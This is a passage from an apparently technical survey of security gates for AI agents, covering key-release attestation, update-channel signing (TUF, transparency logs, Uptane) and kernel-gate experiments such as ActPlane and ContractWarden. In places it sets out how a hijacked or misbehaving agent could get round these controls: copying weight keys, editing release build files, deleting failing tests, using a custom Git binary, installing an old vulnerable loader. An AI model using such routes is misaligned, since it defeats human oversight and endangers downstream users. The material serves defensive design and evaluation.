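Remote signing is the clearest case of the second approach. The agent sends a document to the signer. If the signer accepts the document, it returns a signature valid only for that document. The outbound proxy in OpenAI's hosted containers, which inserts secrets into approved requests, works on the same principle.

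This approach is less useful for encrypted data. Weights are too large for a key service to decrypt conveniently, so companies encrypt them with a data key and then encrypt the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The service uses the master key to decrypt the data key and sends the data key to the guest, which can then decrypt the weights. Even if the service decrypted the data itself, the guest would receive the plain data and could copy it.

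### A machine taken over at minute 5

Suppose a confidential virtual machine runs a model and an agent. At minute 0 it passes attestation and gets a 15-minute lease, which permits it to hold or use certain secrets for that time. It receives the decryption key for the model's weights and a login token for a package repository, and it may send requests to a remote signer. At minute 5 an attacker exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel inside the virtual machine. At minute 8 the company notices and revokes the machine's access.

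| What the machine received | Minutes 5 to 8 | Minutes 8 to 15 | After minute 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key for the weights | Attacker copies it | Copy still works | Copy still works |
| Login token | Attacker can log in | Works unless the repository checks for revocation | Repository refuses it |
| Access to a remote signer | Attacker can request signatures | Signer refuses | Signer refuses |

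The lease doesn't protect the weights, because the decryption key still works after the lease expires. The company can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the old key still decrypts any old copy. Replacing a key does more to protect data that arrive later, such as next week's customer files.

The key is also much easier to steal than the weights because it is typically only 32 bytes long. If the weights take up one terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying them takes about 28 hours, so three minutes would yield less than 0.2% of them. But an attacker who can get the encrypted weights elsewhere needs only the key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that companies may store the encrypted weights with weaker protection. The encrypted copy is therefore worth guarding too, even though it is unreadable without the key.

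The signer limits the damage only if it enforces its own rules. In three minutes, an agent could request hundreds of signatures, and each would stay valid after the company revoked the machine's access. The signer could allow only one release an hour or require a second approval, but a package's hash doesn't reveal whether the package contains a back door. This problem is most serious for keys that sign software releases.

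The outcome is worse if nobody notices the attack. At minute 15 the machine requests a lease renewal and sends new evidence with a new nonce. The measurements still match because the attacker changed the running kernel, not the image the machine loaded, so the service renews the lease. Schambach and colleagues measure the application while it runs, but they use a module in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel could falsify the measurement. A stricter service could require the machine to restart from the approved image before each renewal. This would remove an attacker whose changes exist only in memory, but the same flaw might let them back in, and restarting a large model every 15 minutes would be impractical.

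If the attacker had taken over only the hypervisor, the confidential virtual machine should have protected all three secrets, barring hardware attacks such as TEE.fail.

### Approval by several people

A company can require several people to approve a key's release or use, so that one compromised administrator cannot authorize it alone. The key service usually counts the approvals, in which case whoever controls the service's software can skip the count.

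The company can avoid this by splitting the key itself. To let any two of three people recover a key, software draws a random line whose height at position 0 is the key, and gives each person a share, which is the line's height at position 1, 2 or 3. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, while one share leaves every key equally possible, provided the software does the arithmetic in a suitable finite number system. But when two people combine their shares, the whole key exists on some machine, and an attacker there can copy it. Threshold signing avoids this risk because each person's device produces part of a signature and no machine ever holds the whole key.

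For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose the simpler safeguard of keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This makes it much harder to request a key at an unexpected time. It suits weights, which a server loads occasionally, but not credentials that an agent needs all day.

Requiring several approvers also adds little protection if they all rely on the same agent-written description of the request. Approvers can fairly easily judge a request to load a known model at a planned time, but a request to sign a package with thousands of changed lines is much harder.

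### Short-lived credentials and revocation

Short-lived credentials reduce the need to notice an attack quickly. The tokens in one of Cohere's two attestation methods last only a few minutes. But the machine must keep contacting the service that issues them, so an outage there soon stops the work. Expiry is also more reliable than instructing a compromised machine to delete its secrets, because an attacker can ignore or block the instruction, whereas blocking the network also prevents the machine from renewing its credentials.

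Revocation has to cover old software as well as stolen keys. If engineers find a flaw in an approved image and replace it, they must also remove the old image's measurements from the release policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old image on genuine hardware, pass attestation, exploit the known flaw and take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is the protected environment the image runs in).

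In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, a model whose key the provider has disabled must fail to decrypt "during boot or startup". Disabling the key does not stop a model that is already running, because its weights are in memory, so the provider also needs the operator to shut it down.

Strict checks sometimes reject trustworthy machines. NVIDIA reported that a legitimate repair to the memory of some Hopper GPUs changed their measurements and made attestation fail under older drivers. Updates to firmware, drivers or the guest image also change the evidence, so NVIDIA tells operators in *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* to renew the approved values before they release production keys. An administrator whose service has stopped may be tempted to approve whatever values the machine now reports, which would defeat the check.

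### What attestation does not cover

Attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded. It doesn't establish that the software is free of flaws or show what it will do with new input. This is a serious limit for AI agents, because the same program and weights can do helpful work or obey a malicious instruction in a document, and the measurements are identical in both cases. Key release can therefore confine an agent's secrets to a known machine, but another gate has to check what the agent does with them.

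NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several dangers that its virtual-machine architecture does not cover:

- a malicious image from the model provider
- flaws in the software that runs the model
- an application that logs the prompts and answers it handles
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, such as differences in timing that reveal secrets
- physical attacks
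- denial of service

For the container version, NVIDIA adds that an attacker may change settings or storage that the cluster's management software supplies, unless the application protects against this.

The first item is a particular concern for the bank in the weight-loading example, because the model provider chooses the image and approves its measurements. A provider that wanted the bank's data could approve an image that sends the data out. The bank needs to review the image's source code or have someone independent do so, and it should also restrict the machine's network connections itself.

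The operator's ability to deny service is a drawback for customers who need the model to keep running, but it is useful for stopping a harmful agent. The operator can cut the power or the network even when the guest is fully compromised and the key service has made a mistake. This works only on machines the operator controls. If the agent has already sent the decryption key and a copy of the encrypted weights elsewhere, switching off the original machine does not stop anyone from using them there.

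## How update-channel gates control what is shipped and installed

When the agent in the running example publishes its release, other firms install it on machines the company does not control, where the company's kernel gate, hypervisor and key service have no effect. The update channel is the last place where anyone can stop the code before it runs on those machines.

A similar channel delivers the kernel, hypervisor, sandbox policy, model and extensions to the agent's own machine. An agent that can publish a new sandbox policy can replace the old one without having to break it. The update-channel gate therefore limits what an agent can ship to other people and also keeps the agent from replacing the other gates.

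### From commit to installation

The agent submits its repair as a commit, a recorded set of edits to the source code. On a carefully run project, the commit then goes through up to eight checks.

1. Review. A second person reads the change, and the code host refuses to merge it without that person's approval. The approval has to apply to one exact commit. Otherwise the agent could add a line afterwards and keep the approval.
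2. Isolated build. A fresh machine, on which the agent has no login, fetches the approved commit and compiles it. This guards against code that someone adds after review, as the SolarWinds attackers did.
3. Provenance. The build service signs a statement of which commit it built, how it built it and what came out. A package that the agent compiled on its own machine has no such statement.
4. Publishing. The package repository accepts an upload only from that build service, working on that project.
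5. Signature. The holders of the release keys sign a list that includes the new package, or decline to.
6. Staged rollout. A small share of customers receives the release first, and the company widens the rollout if nothing goes wrong.
7. Verification by the client. The customer's installer checks the signatures, the version and the package's hash.
8. Secure boot. If the update replaces a kernel or other start-up software, the firmware checks its signature again when the machine next starts. A library like the one in the example never reaches this check.

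Only review and staged rollout check what the code does. The other gates check where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. If a reviewer approves a back door, the later signatures will all still be genuine. The XZ back door of 2024 carried a maintainer's valid signature.

Staged rollout catches crashes, such as those the 2024 CrowdStrike update caused, much more reliably than it catches back doors. Suppose 10,000 machines use the library and 1% of them get the release first. If it crashes one machine in twenty, the chance that all 100 run normally is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company will almost certainly notice. A back door that waits a month, or acts only at one customer, will probably get through the rollout undetected.

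### What provenance establishes

In-toto, one of the two main provenance schemes, covers the whole chain of steps. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, McCann (2026) describes how a project writes a layout of the steps it expects and a verifier compares signed records from each step with that layout. The records contain hashes of each step's input and output files. If an AI agent changes a file between review and build, the hash of the build's input no longer matches the hash of what the reviewer approved, and the verifier rejects the package.

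SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades software builds. Level 1 of its current build track requires provenance, a record of how the software was built. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the provenance. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's commands. Level 3 is the one that matters for an agent, because the agent's tests and build scripts run on the build machine. At level 2, a malicious script might reach the key and sign false provenance.

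Neither scheme requires a person to keep a signing key for years. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sigstore, a free signing service, removes that need. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity. Anyone who downloads the package checks that the expected identity signed it while the certificate was valid. A build service can log in the same way, so a repository can accept uploads from a project's release build instead of from whoever has the password. According to McCann, Sigstore-based provenance began in 2023 at npm, the main JavaScript repository, and in 2024 at PyPI, its Python counterpart.

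The agent then has no long-lived key to steal, but if it controls the build, it can still request a valid signature under the project's identity.

### The Update Framework

A valid signature on a package does not show that the package is current. An attacker between the repository and the customer can deliver an old version with a known flaw (a rollback attack) or keep reporting that no update exists (a freeze attack). If a single key signs everything, an attacker who steals it can also sign malicious updates. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification prompted by flaws its founders found in Linux package managers, addresses these problems by dividing the signing among four roles.

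- Root names the keys for every role, including its own, and the number of signatures that each role needs. The installer comes with a trusted copy of the first root file.
- Targets lists the released files with their sizes and hashes. It can delegate part of this list, such as one directory, to a team with its own keys.
- Snapshot lists the current version of every targets file, so an attacker cannot combine lists from different dates.
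- Timestamp gives the hash and version of the current snapshot. A server signs a new copy at short intervals, and each copy soon expires.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp and snapshot metadata are separate files because the timestamp key has to stay online, where it is easier to steal, while the snapshot key can stay offline.

Suppose the company protects its library with four signed files. Any three of five root keys can sign the root file, which is valid for a year. Any two of three targets keys can sign the targets file, which lists the releases and is valid for 90 days. One snapshot key signs the snapshot file, which is valid for a week, and one timestamp key signs the timestamp file, which is valid for a day. A customer's installer last received root file 4, targets file 41, snapshot file 96 and timestamp file 812. It now checks for an update.

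1. The installer notes the time and asks for root file 5. If the file exists, three of the keys named in file 4 must have signed it, as must the number of keys that file 5 itself demands. The installer continues until it finds no newer root file, and stops if the newest has expired. A machine that has been off for two years can catch up this way.
2. It fetches timestamp 813. It refuses the file if the signature is wrong, the number is below 812 or the date has passed.
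3. It fetches snapshot 97 and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp. It also refuses a snapshot that has expired, gives a targets version below 41 or omits a targets file that the previous snapshot listed.
4. It fetches targets file 42, which needs two valid signatures, the version number that the snapshot gives and a date that has not passed.
5. It downloads the library, stops if the download exceeds the listed size, and compares the hash. Only then can the update software use the file.

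The version numbers prevent rollback, and the expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. The next table shows what a thief could do with each key if the thief can also control what the customer's machine receives.

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network only | Hide new releases | The timestamp expires within a day |
| Timestamp key | Hide new releases for longer | The snapshot expires within a week |
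| Snapshot key | Nothing alone | The timestamp holds the real snapshot's hash |
| Timestamp and snapshot keys | Hide releases for longer still, or mix lists from different dates | The targets file expires within 90 days |
| One targets key | Nothing | The list needs two signatures |
| Two targets keys | Sign a malicious release, but not deliver it | The snapshot and timestamp do not match it |
| Two targets keys, plus the snapshot and timestamp keys | Install malicious software on customers' machines | Root holders can replace the keys, but the thief can hide this until the root file expires |
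| One or two root keys | Nothing | The root file needs three signatures |
| Three root keys | Appoint new keys for every role and install anything | Only a repair outside the channel |

If attackers steal three root keys, the specification advises the owner to assume that they have taken over the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

Automation can undo part of this protection. If a server signs a new snapshot and timestamp whenever it receives a properly signed targets file, a thief with two targets keys and permission to upload can complete the attack without the snapshot or timestamp keys. The company has to either make the server wait for independent approval or accept that risk.

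The thresholds help most when the keys are hard to steal together. If each root key independently had a 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least three of five would be

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

For two of three targets keys, the figure would be about 0.7%. These figures are of little use if all the keys are in one cloud account, or if one agent manages all the laptops that hold them. An agent that already holds one of the three targets keys needs only one more signature.

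Expiry also depends on the customer's clock. A hostile host that sets a virtual machine's clock back can make an expired file look current.

### Where the design meets practice

TUF's stated goals forbid online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. Python's *PEP 458*, an accepted design for adding TUF to PyPI, departs from this because developers expect a package to be available as soon as they upload it. Under this design, PyPI signs for packages with an online key. The root and targets keys stay offline, and the targets keys exist only long enough to sign once. Root and targets files expire after a year, and timestamp and snapshot files expire after a day. An attacker who takes over PyPI's signing server can forge packages until the administrators use the offline keys to revoke the online one, but an attacker who only tampers with a mirror can't.

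A company faces the same choice if it wants its agent's repairs to reach customers within minutes, because publishing that fast requires a signing key that software can use without waiting for a person.

The extra files need not be large. Python estimated that, with PyPI's list split into 16,384 parts, signed lists would add 5 to 9% to the average download for returning users, though they would add about 69% to a new user's first download.

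A participant in the forum discussion of *PEP 458* objected that the proposal neither prevents nor identifies malicious packages that an authorised person publishes. The objection is right and applies to TUF generally.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the daily re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader on a machine that runs an agent, because an agent that has found a flaw in the machine's kernel may only need to delay the repair by a few weeks to exploit it.

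### Exposing a secret signature

An attacker who steals enough keys can send a malicious release to a single victim while everyone else gets the legitimate one, and the company may never learn about it. Merrill and colleagues point out that TUF does not prevent this, because a repository can present different files to different users.

A transparency log, a public list to which its operator can only add, makes such releases visible. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root hash, covers everything. An installer can require proof that the log contains a release before accepting it. For a log of a million entries, the proof is about 20 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Anyone can run a monitor, a program that reads each new entry and raises an alarm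 if, for example, the company did not make that release.

In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) built a log for the packages of Debian, a Linux distribution, and identified how a malicious package could be logged yet escape notice. The attacker sends the victim a malicious version, say 1.2.1, and immediately afterwards releases a clean 1.3.0 to everyone. Both versions are in the log, but almost nobody installs or examines the first. Hof and Carle propose publishing releases at fixed intervals, or raising an alarm when two follow closely. The log also keeps the source code, so monitors can rebuild each package and trace a mismatch to whoever compiled it, or malicious source to the maintainer who signed it. Hof and Carle replayed more than 3,000 Debian updates from two years and found many irregularities, so a real monitor would have to distinguish attacks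 from many ordinary irregularities.

The log's operator, or a thief with its key, could still show one victim a false copy of the log. To prevent this, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the signer send every statement to a large group of independent witnesses, who add their own signatures before any client accepts it. To deceive a client that demands W witnesses, an attacker must control W of them or expose the false statement to honest ones. In the paper's tests, about 8,000 witnesses signed in roughly two seconds, and the combined signature was about as short as an ordinary one. The client can check the combined signature without contacting anyone, which matters if the attacker controls its network.

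Witnesses can notice that two different packages have the same version number, but they usually can't tell which is the good one. They also have no reason to refuse a release that looks normal but contains a back door. Logs and witnesses therefore expose packages that were signed in secret, but they don't prevent a malicious package from being signed.

Exposing a bad update in a log can prevent harm only if someone waits before installing it. In *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) describe a system that admits a software image only if the signature is valid, the signer is on the approved list, the log contains the signing event, and the event falls within the certificate's short life. They acknowledge that an attacker who steals an approved identity passes all four checks. They suggest a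 cooling-off period, in which the customer's site does not install an image until its log entry has reached a certain age.

Suppose the company's monitor checks the log every hour, entries take about 12 minutes to appear, and staff need four hours to investigate an alarm. The cooling-off period would have to be longer than five hours, and urgent security fixes would be held just as long as other updates. Fotiou and colleagues say detection takes no longer than the monitoring interval, but this assumes that the monitor recognises the bad event. If the thief is an agent that usually signs ten releases a week, an eleventh signed under the same identity would look normal to the monitor.

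### Uptane's separation of duties

Uptane, a TUF-based standard for updating vehicle software, separates approving software from choosing where to install it. One repository lists all the software the manufacturer has approved, with the important keys kept offline. A second, the director, is online and selects the versions for each vehicle. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) says that the vehicle first sends the director a signed report of what each of its computers runs, and the director returns instructions tied to each computer's serial number.

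A computer that performs the full check installs software only if both repositories list it. Someone who takes over the director can choose an unsuitable combination of approved versions but can't add a malicious version. Small computers that can't perform the full check rely on the director's list alone, so they don't have this protection.

The same division suits an agent that manages servers. The agent could act as the director and decide which machines get which approved version, while people control the list of approved versions.

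### Which credentials the agent may hold

In the running example, the agent needs a repair to be published, but it doesn't need the power to publish it itself. The table shows one workable division of powers.

| Credential or right | Should the agent hold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Yes | Review comes afterwards |
| Approve or merge a change | No | It would be reviewing its own work |
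| Change the build or release instructions | Only with separate approval | They decide what runs under the publishing identity |
| Start a release build of an approved commit | Yes, with a rate limit | The reviewer has already fixed the content |
| Publishing token or targets key | No | It could skip the review and the build |
| Pause a rollout | Yes | A mistake causes only delay |
| Widen a rollout | No | It would be judging its own release |
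| Root key, or control of the rules above | No | It could give itself every other right |

When a company withholds publishing rights from an agent, the build instructions are the easiest thing to overlook. Many projects keep them in the same repository as the code, so an agent with permission to edit the code can also edit the file that defines the release build. If that build can publish, the agent can publish by changing a few lines. A remote signer doesn't prevent this by itself, because it signs whatever the authorised build sends.

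The reviewer also has to be independent of the agent. A second copy of the same model may read the same malicious instruction in a bug report and respond the same way. Human reviewers are more independent, but an agent can submit more changes in a day than they can read carefully. Limiting how many changes the agent can have open at once may protect the review better than requiring another signature.

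The agent can also bring in code through the components it chooses. In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker gives a package in a public repository the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number, so the installer picks the public one. McCann looked at eight package systems and found that none defended against this by combining mandatory publisher and repository signatures with a cryptographic check, made by the installer, of which repository may supply which names. His proposed system does both, but it assumes that nobody steals the keys. A simpler step for the company is to record the exact hash of every component and review any change to that record as it would a code change.

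### Updates to the agent's own machine

The company receives updates through the channel that leads to the agent's machine. The agent should have no credential that can approve an update to its kernel, hypervisor, sandbox policy or harness. Policy files need signatures and version numbers, just as kernels do, because an agent with administrator rights might otherwise restore an older, more permissive policy. The *Software Update System* for Fuchsia, a Google operating system, shows that a whole system can use a version of TUF.

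Publishers can use the same machinery for models. A model usually consists of several large files of weights, plus smaller files for its settings and for converting text to tokens. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs a list of the hashes. The machine should check the signature and hashes before loading anything, because some older file formats can run code as they load. The list should also cover the small files, because a changed prompt template can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

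The signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has changed the files since signing, but it doesn't show that the training was sound. A model that learned a hidden trigger from poisoned data can still have a valid signature. Further training changes every hash, so whoever adapts a model has to sign the result, and a customer who wants its full history needs provenance for each stage.

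Extensions, which give an agent new tools or instructions, are harder to cover. Some consist only of text that tells the model how to do a task, so a malware scanner may find nothing wrong with a harmful one. Others are short descriptions of a tool that runs on someone else's server. A signature on the description stays valid when the server's owner changes what the tool does, so the network policy and the credentials the tool receives offer more protection than the signature. The company should also decide which extensions the agent may install, because an agent that chooses its own can install one that a malicious document recommends.

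### Whether the update was installed

All these checks run on the customer's machine, so an attacker who controls that machine can skip them. The attacker can refuse an update that would fix the flaw they used, then report that the installation succeeded. The repository has no way to detect the false report. Asokan and colleagues note that TUF and Uptane do not verify that a device has installed an update correctly.

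Their own system, built for small connected devices, adds this check. A local controller approves each update, and after installation the device must return attested proof of the software it now holds. On a server, start-up measurements can serve the same purpose. If the company orders a new kernel and the machine restarts with the old one, the measurements show this, and the key service can withhold the machine's credentials until it runs the required version. An attacker can still refuse the update, but the machine then loses the access those credentials provide.

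These measurements cover only the software the machine loaded at start-up, so they don't change if an attacker gets back in after the restart. Longer records also include each program the kernel loads later, but they depend on the kernel to add entries accurately.

Legitimate updates change the measurements, as tampering does, so a verifier with a list of approved hashes cannot tell them apart. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) addresses this with a proxy that takes packages from several mirrors, makes their installation scripts predictable and adds a signature for each file. The proxy handled 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main collections and made the collections 3.6% larger. The verifier can then accept any file with a valid signature instead of keeping a list of hashes. But old files keep their valid signatures,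 so the verifier must still check versions to detect a machine that has refused an update.

### Replacing the Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot, the last of the eight checks, recently needed an update to its keys. A PC's firmware holds a list of certificates used to verify software that may start the machine, and a list of forbidden software. It also holds key exchange certificates, whose owners may change those lists, and a platform key, which normally belongs to the manufacturer and authorises changes to the key exchange certificates.

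Most PCs rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Two of them had expiry dates in June 2026: the key exchange certificate, and the one used to verify other companies' start-up software, including the small loader that most Linux distributions use. The certificate for Windows's own loader expires in October 2026. Microsoft issued replacements in 2023, but each manufacturer had to use its platform key to authorise the new key exchange certificate on its machines.

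The firmware must accept the new certificate before the machine gets a loader that only that certificate can verify, or the machine will not start. Like a kernel update, the change can also lock the owner out of a sealed disk key. Virtual machines have their own emulated firmware with its own lists, so a rented virtual machine that runs an agent may need the new certificate separately from the server it runs on.

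A machine that missed the replacement keeps starting with its existing loader after the old certificates expire, because firmware generally ignores expiry dates at start-up. But it can't accept later additions to the forbidden list that rely on the new key exchange certificate, or start a loader that relies only on the new certificates. A June without widespread start-up failures would be poor evidence that the replacement succeeded, so an operator has to check the lists on each machine.

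Under TUF, the same neglect interrupts updates. An installer whose root file has expired refuses further updates and reports the problem, so the owner finds out. Secure Boot lets the machine keep running, but its forbidden list may no longer be receiving new entries. If researchers later find a flaw in an old signed loader, an agent with administrator rights on such a machine could install that loader, restart and take control before the kernel's own gates load.

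## Experiments on effectiveness and cost

A gate is worth installing only if it stops enough bad actions to justify slowing down or wrongly refusing some legitimate work. The fullest experiments on this with AI agents tested kernel gates, and two research groups published detailed experiments of this kind in 2026. Researchers have also measured the slowdown from confidential GPUs, which matter when a key-release gate protects a model's weights.

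### The rules that projects give their agents

ActPlane, the kernel gate for rules that agents write themselves, appeared in June 2026. Zheng and colleagues based its design on their survey of instruction files from 64 projects, for which they favored recent AI-agent projects. They divided the files into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on the agent's actions, and the rest described the project.

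| What a check would have to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration rather than another |
| A single system event | 29% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
| Several events, or the flow of data between them | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

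ActPlane is built for policies about system events, which make up 45% of the total. Programs that check source code are better suited to policies about file contents.

Of the checkable policies, 26.4% are enforceable as written, 64.2% require knowledge of the project, and 9.4% require knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change. Policies about several events are the hardest to enforce, because the gate has to track earlier events and 95% of these policies also depend on context. Yet 81% of the projects had at least one policy of this kind.

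### How an ActPlane rule works

An ActPlane rule names a source, such as the agent's program, and an operation, such as starting "git commit". It also states what happens when the operation involves that source, any exception, and a reason to show the agent. One rule from the survey kills every commit unless "go test", which runs a Go program's tests, has succeeded since the agent last changed a Go file.

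1. The agent edits a source file. The kernel records the write, so the agent may not commit yet.
2. It runs the tests and one fails. The test program ends with an error code, so the agent still may not commit.
3. The agent tries to commit anyway. The kernel kills the process, and ActPlane tells the agent to run the tests first.
4. The agent repairs the code, the tests pass, and the commit goes through.
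5. If the agent edits another Go file, it has to run the tests again before its next commit.

The rule checks only the program's name and one word of its arguments. An agent could satisfy it by testing one small part of the project or by deleting the failing test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom Git program would also avoid the rule, although the kernel would still detect its file writes and connections.

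A rule can have one of three effects. "Notify" only sends the agent a message, "block" refuses the operation before it happens, and "kill" ends the process after the operation, by which time a single write or connection may already have taken effect. According to ActPlane's code documentation, blocking requires BPF to be on the kernel's list of active security modules.

ActPlane uses labels to enforce rules about the flow of data. Suppose a rule forbids sending data from ".env", a file that often holds passwords, over the network. A process that reads the file receives a label. Any file that process then writes receives the same label, as does any process that reads the new file. When a labelled process tries to connect to the network, the kernel blocks the connection. The kernel stores the labels as bits in a 64-bit number, so passing them on takes a single operation.

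This is the coarser form of label tracking. Labels are only added, never removed, so a long session can end with most of the agent's files restricted. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. That fits poorly with the principle that child processes inherit their parent's labels, and an agent that could start such a subprocess whenever it chose could also remove a label it was meant to keep.

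### Why an agent may only tighten the rules

Because a malicious document may have hijacked the agent, ActPlane never lets it loosen the rules it inherited. It assigns each tree of processes to a domain D, with

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + rules added in D.

A helper agent inherits all the rules of the agent that starts it and may add its own. A checker inside the kernel rejects any proposed change that would delete or alter an inherited rule.

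The checker also rejects new labels that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. For example, if an inherited rule forbids connections unless the process carries the label "approved", an agent that could create that label would gain network access without changing the rule.

### A test on 190 recorded tasks

Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from 15 of the projects and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write five traces for each. A trace is a record of an agent's work, including the user's prompts, file operations and commands. Two traces obey the rule but come close to breaking it. The other three break it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script the agent wrote earlier, and one through a side effect hidden in a harmless-looking file. The researchers replayed each trace's actions, then let another model, Qwen3.6-27B, continue as the agent for up to five steps.

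The researchers compared ActPlane with three checks at the tool layer, where the harness receives the model's requests. One uses a language model to judge each request, and another looks for forbidden patterns in the text. The third, FIDES, tracks labels on data that passes between tools, but not inside the programs those tools start. They also tested ActPlane without its explanations, so the agent received only a generic refusal.

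| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Permitted work left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the tool-layer checks detected 34–40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. Two-thirds of the violations in the test were indirect, and the tool-layer checks missed almost all of these because the forbidden step took place inside a program that an acceptable request had started. ActPlane's advantage from running in the kernel would be much smaller if real agents mostly break rules directly, and the test does not measure how often they do.

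A system counted as correct only if it detected the violation and the agent then learned what was wrong and tried to comply. This is why ActPlane scored low without explanations, even though it still detected 75.4% of violations. The agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations with explanations and after 31.4% without them. Explanations are therefore very useful for an agent that makes honest mistakes. But a hijacked agent might use the same explanation to find a way around the rule, so the detection rate matters more for security.

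Even that rate can include violations that the kernel did not prevent, because a visible warning counted as a success under the scoring instructions, whether or not the forbidden operation went ahead. When a model translated all 607 policies about system events into ActPlane's language, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent.

ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted traces, or 24%. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of these false alarms. Ordinary work should cause fewer, because the researchers designed the permitted traces to resemble violations. Without explanations there was only one false alarm, probably because the warnings never reached the agent and so did not distract it.

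When the researchers showed the rule-writing model the violations that ActPlane had failed to handle and let it revise each rule once, detection rose to 94.7%. They measured this on the same traces, so the result is good evidence that people can repair a faulty rule after an incident, but weak evidence that the repaired rule would catch a new kind of violation.

The scoring is open to some doubt because a language model did it and also served as the agent. Zheng and colleagues checked the cases that the model flagged as uncertain and 50 random ones, and agreed with its scores every time. A repeat with a DeepSeek model gave 77.4% and the same ranking. A larger concern is that ActPlane's developers also built the benchmark and filled much of it with the indirect violations that ActPlane was designed to catch.

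The team also tested ActPlane on OctoBench, an outside benchmark that scores agents on coding tasks, using the 21 of its 217 tasks that had at least one rule ActPlane could check. Scores for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points, but those for complying with rules rose by only 2.8, a modest result for a system whose purpose is compliance.

### When a check on tool calls is enough

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports better results for tool-layer checks in a setting that suits them. It describes a guard whose policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of its tests used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which every action is a well-defined request, such as changing a booking. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records when they ran without the guard. When the guard was in place, it stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them took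 effect.

Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the guard, 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. Only the drop with unexplained refusals was statistically significant. Explanations seem to help here too, though far less than in ActPlane's test, which measured rule compliance rather than task completion.

The guard cannot determine what a shell command will do, so a coding agent that runs scripts also needs a check in the kernel. This kind of guard may be enough for a company whose agent only issues refunds through a fixed tool.

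### A safety test on 361 tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful, such as sending out passwords or altering financial records. Before each run, GPT-5.5 read the task description and wrote rules that the agent could not change. It identified something the kernel could check in 303 of the tasks.

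Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. With it, the kernel stopped the harmful operation in 78 of these, or 74%. The 28 failures were of three kinds:

- The harm was in a chat message, so there was no system event to stop.
- The agent wrote harmful content to a file that it was allowed to write.
- The agent reached a database or file store through a network service, and the kernel had no hook on that route.

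ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

The 74% probably overstates the protection against a hijacked agent. In these tasks, the description contains the harmful request, so the model that writes the rules can see which file or command to forbid. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives in a web page or document that the agent reads after the model has written the rules. The test is a better measure of protection against a user who openly asks for something harmful.

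### ContractWarden's narrower promise

*ContractWarden*, from September 2026, describes a kernel gate with far simpler rules. Before a task starts, a person chooses one of three settings for each listed file or directory. "Allow" adds no restriction, and "deny" refuses access. "No egress" lets the agent use the file but then blocks the agent's access to the network. A model may suggest the settings, but a person must confirm each one.

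The launcher blocks the agent's process while a privileged service installs the settings, attaches them to that process and reads them back to check them. If any step fails, the process stays blocked.

"No egress" works through a single bit, E, on each process and file. When process P reads file F, and when it writes to F, the kernel sets

E(P) ← E(P) or E(F) on a read

E(F) ← E(F) or E(P) on a write.

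A process that has the bit cannot lose it. The kernel checks the bit when a process creates a network socket, when it connects and each time it sends data. An agent could evade the automaton for file F by opening its connection before reading the file. The check on sending prevents this.

The restriction also makes the running example harder to complete. If the company marks the customer's file "no egress", the agent picks up that bit when it reads the file to reproduce the fault, and passes it to the source code it then edits. A separate publishing task would acquire the bit when it read the repaired code, so it could not publish either. The company would need a trusted way to clear the bit, perhaps after a person has reviewed the change. ContractWarden, by design, has no such mechanism, and it also has no list of permitted destinations.

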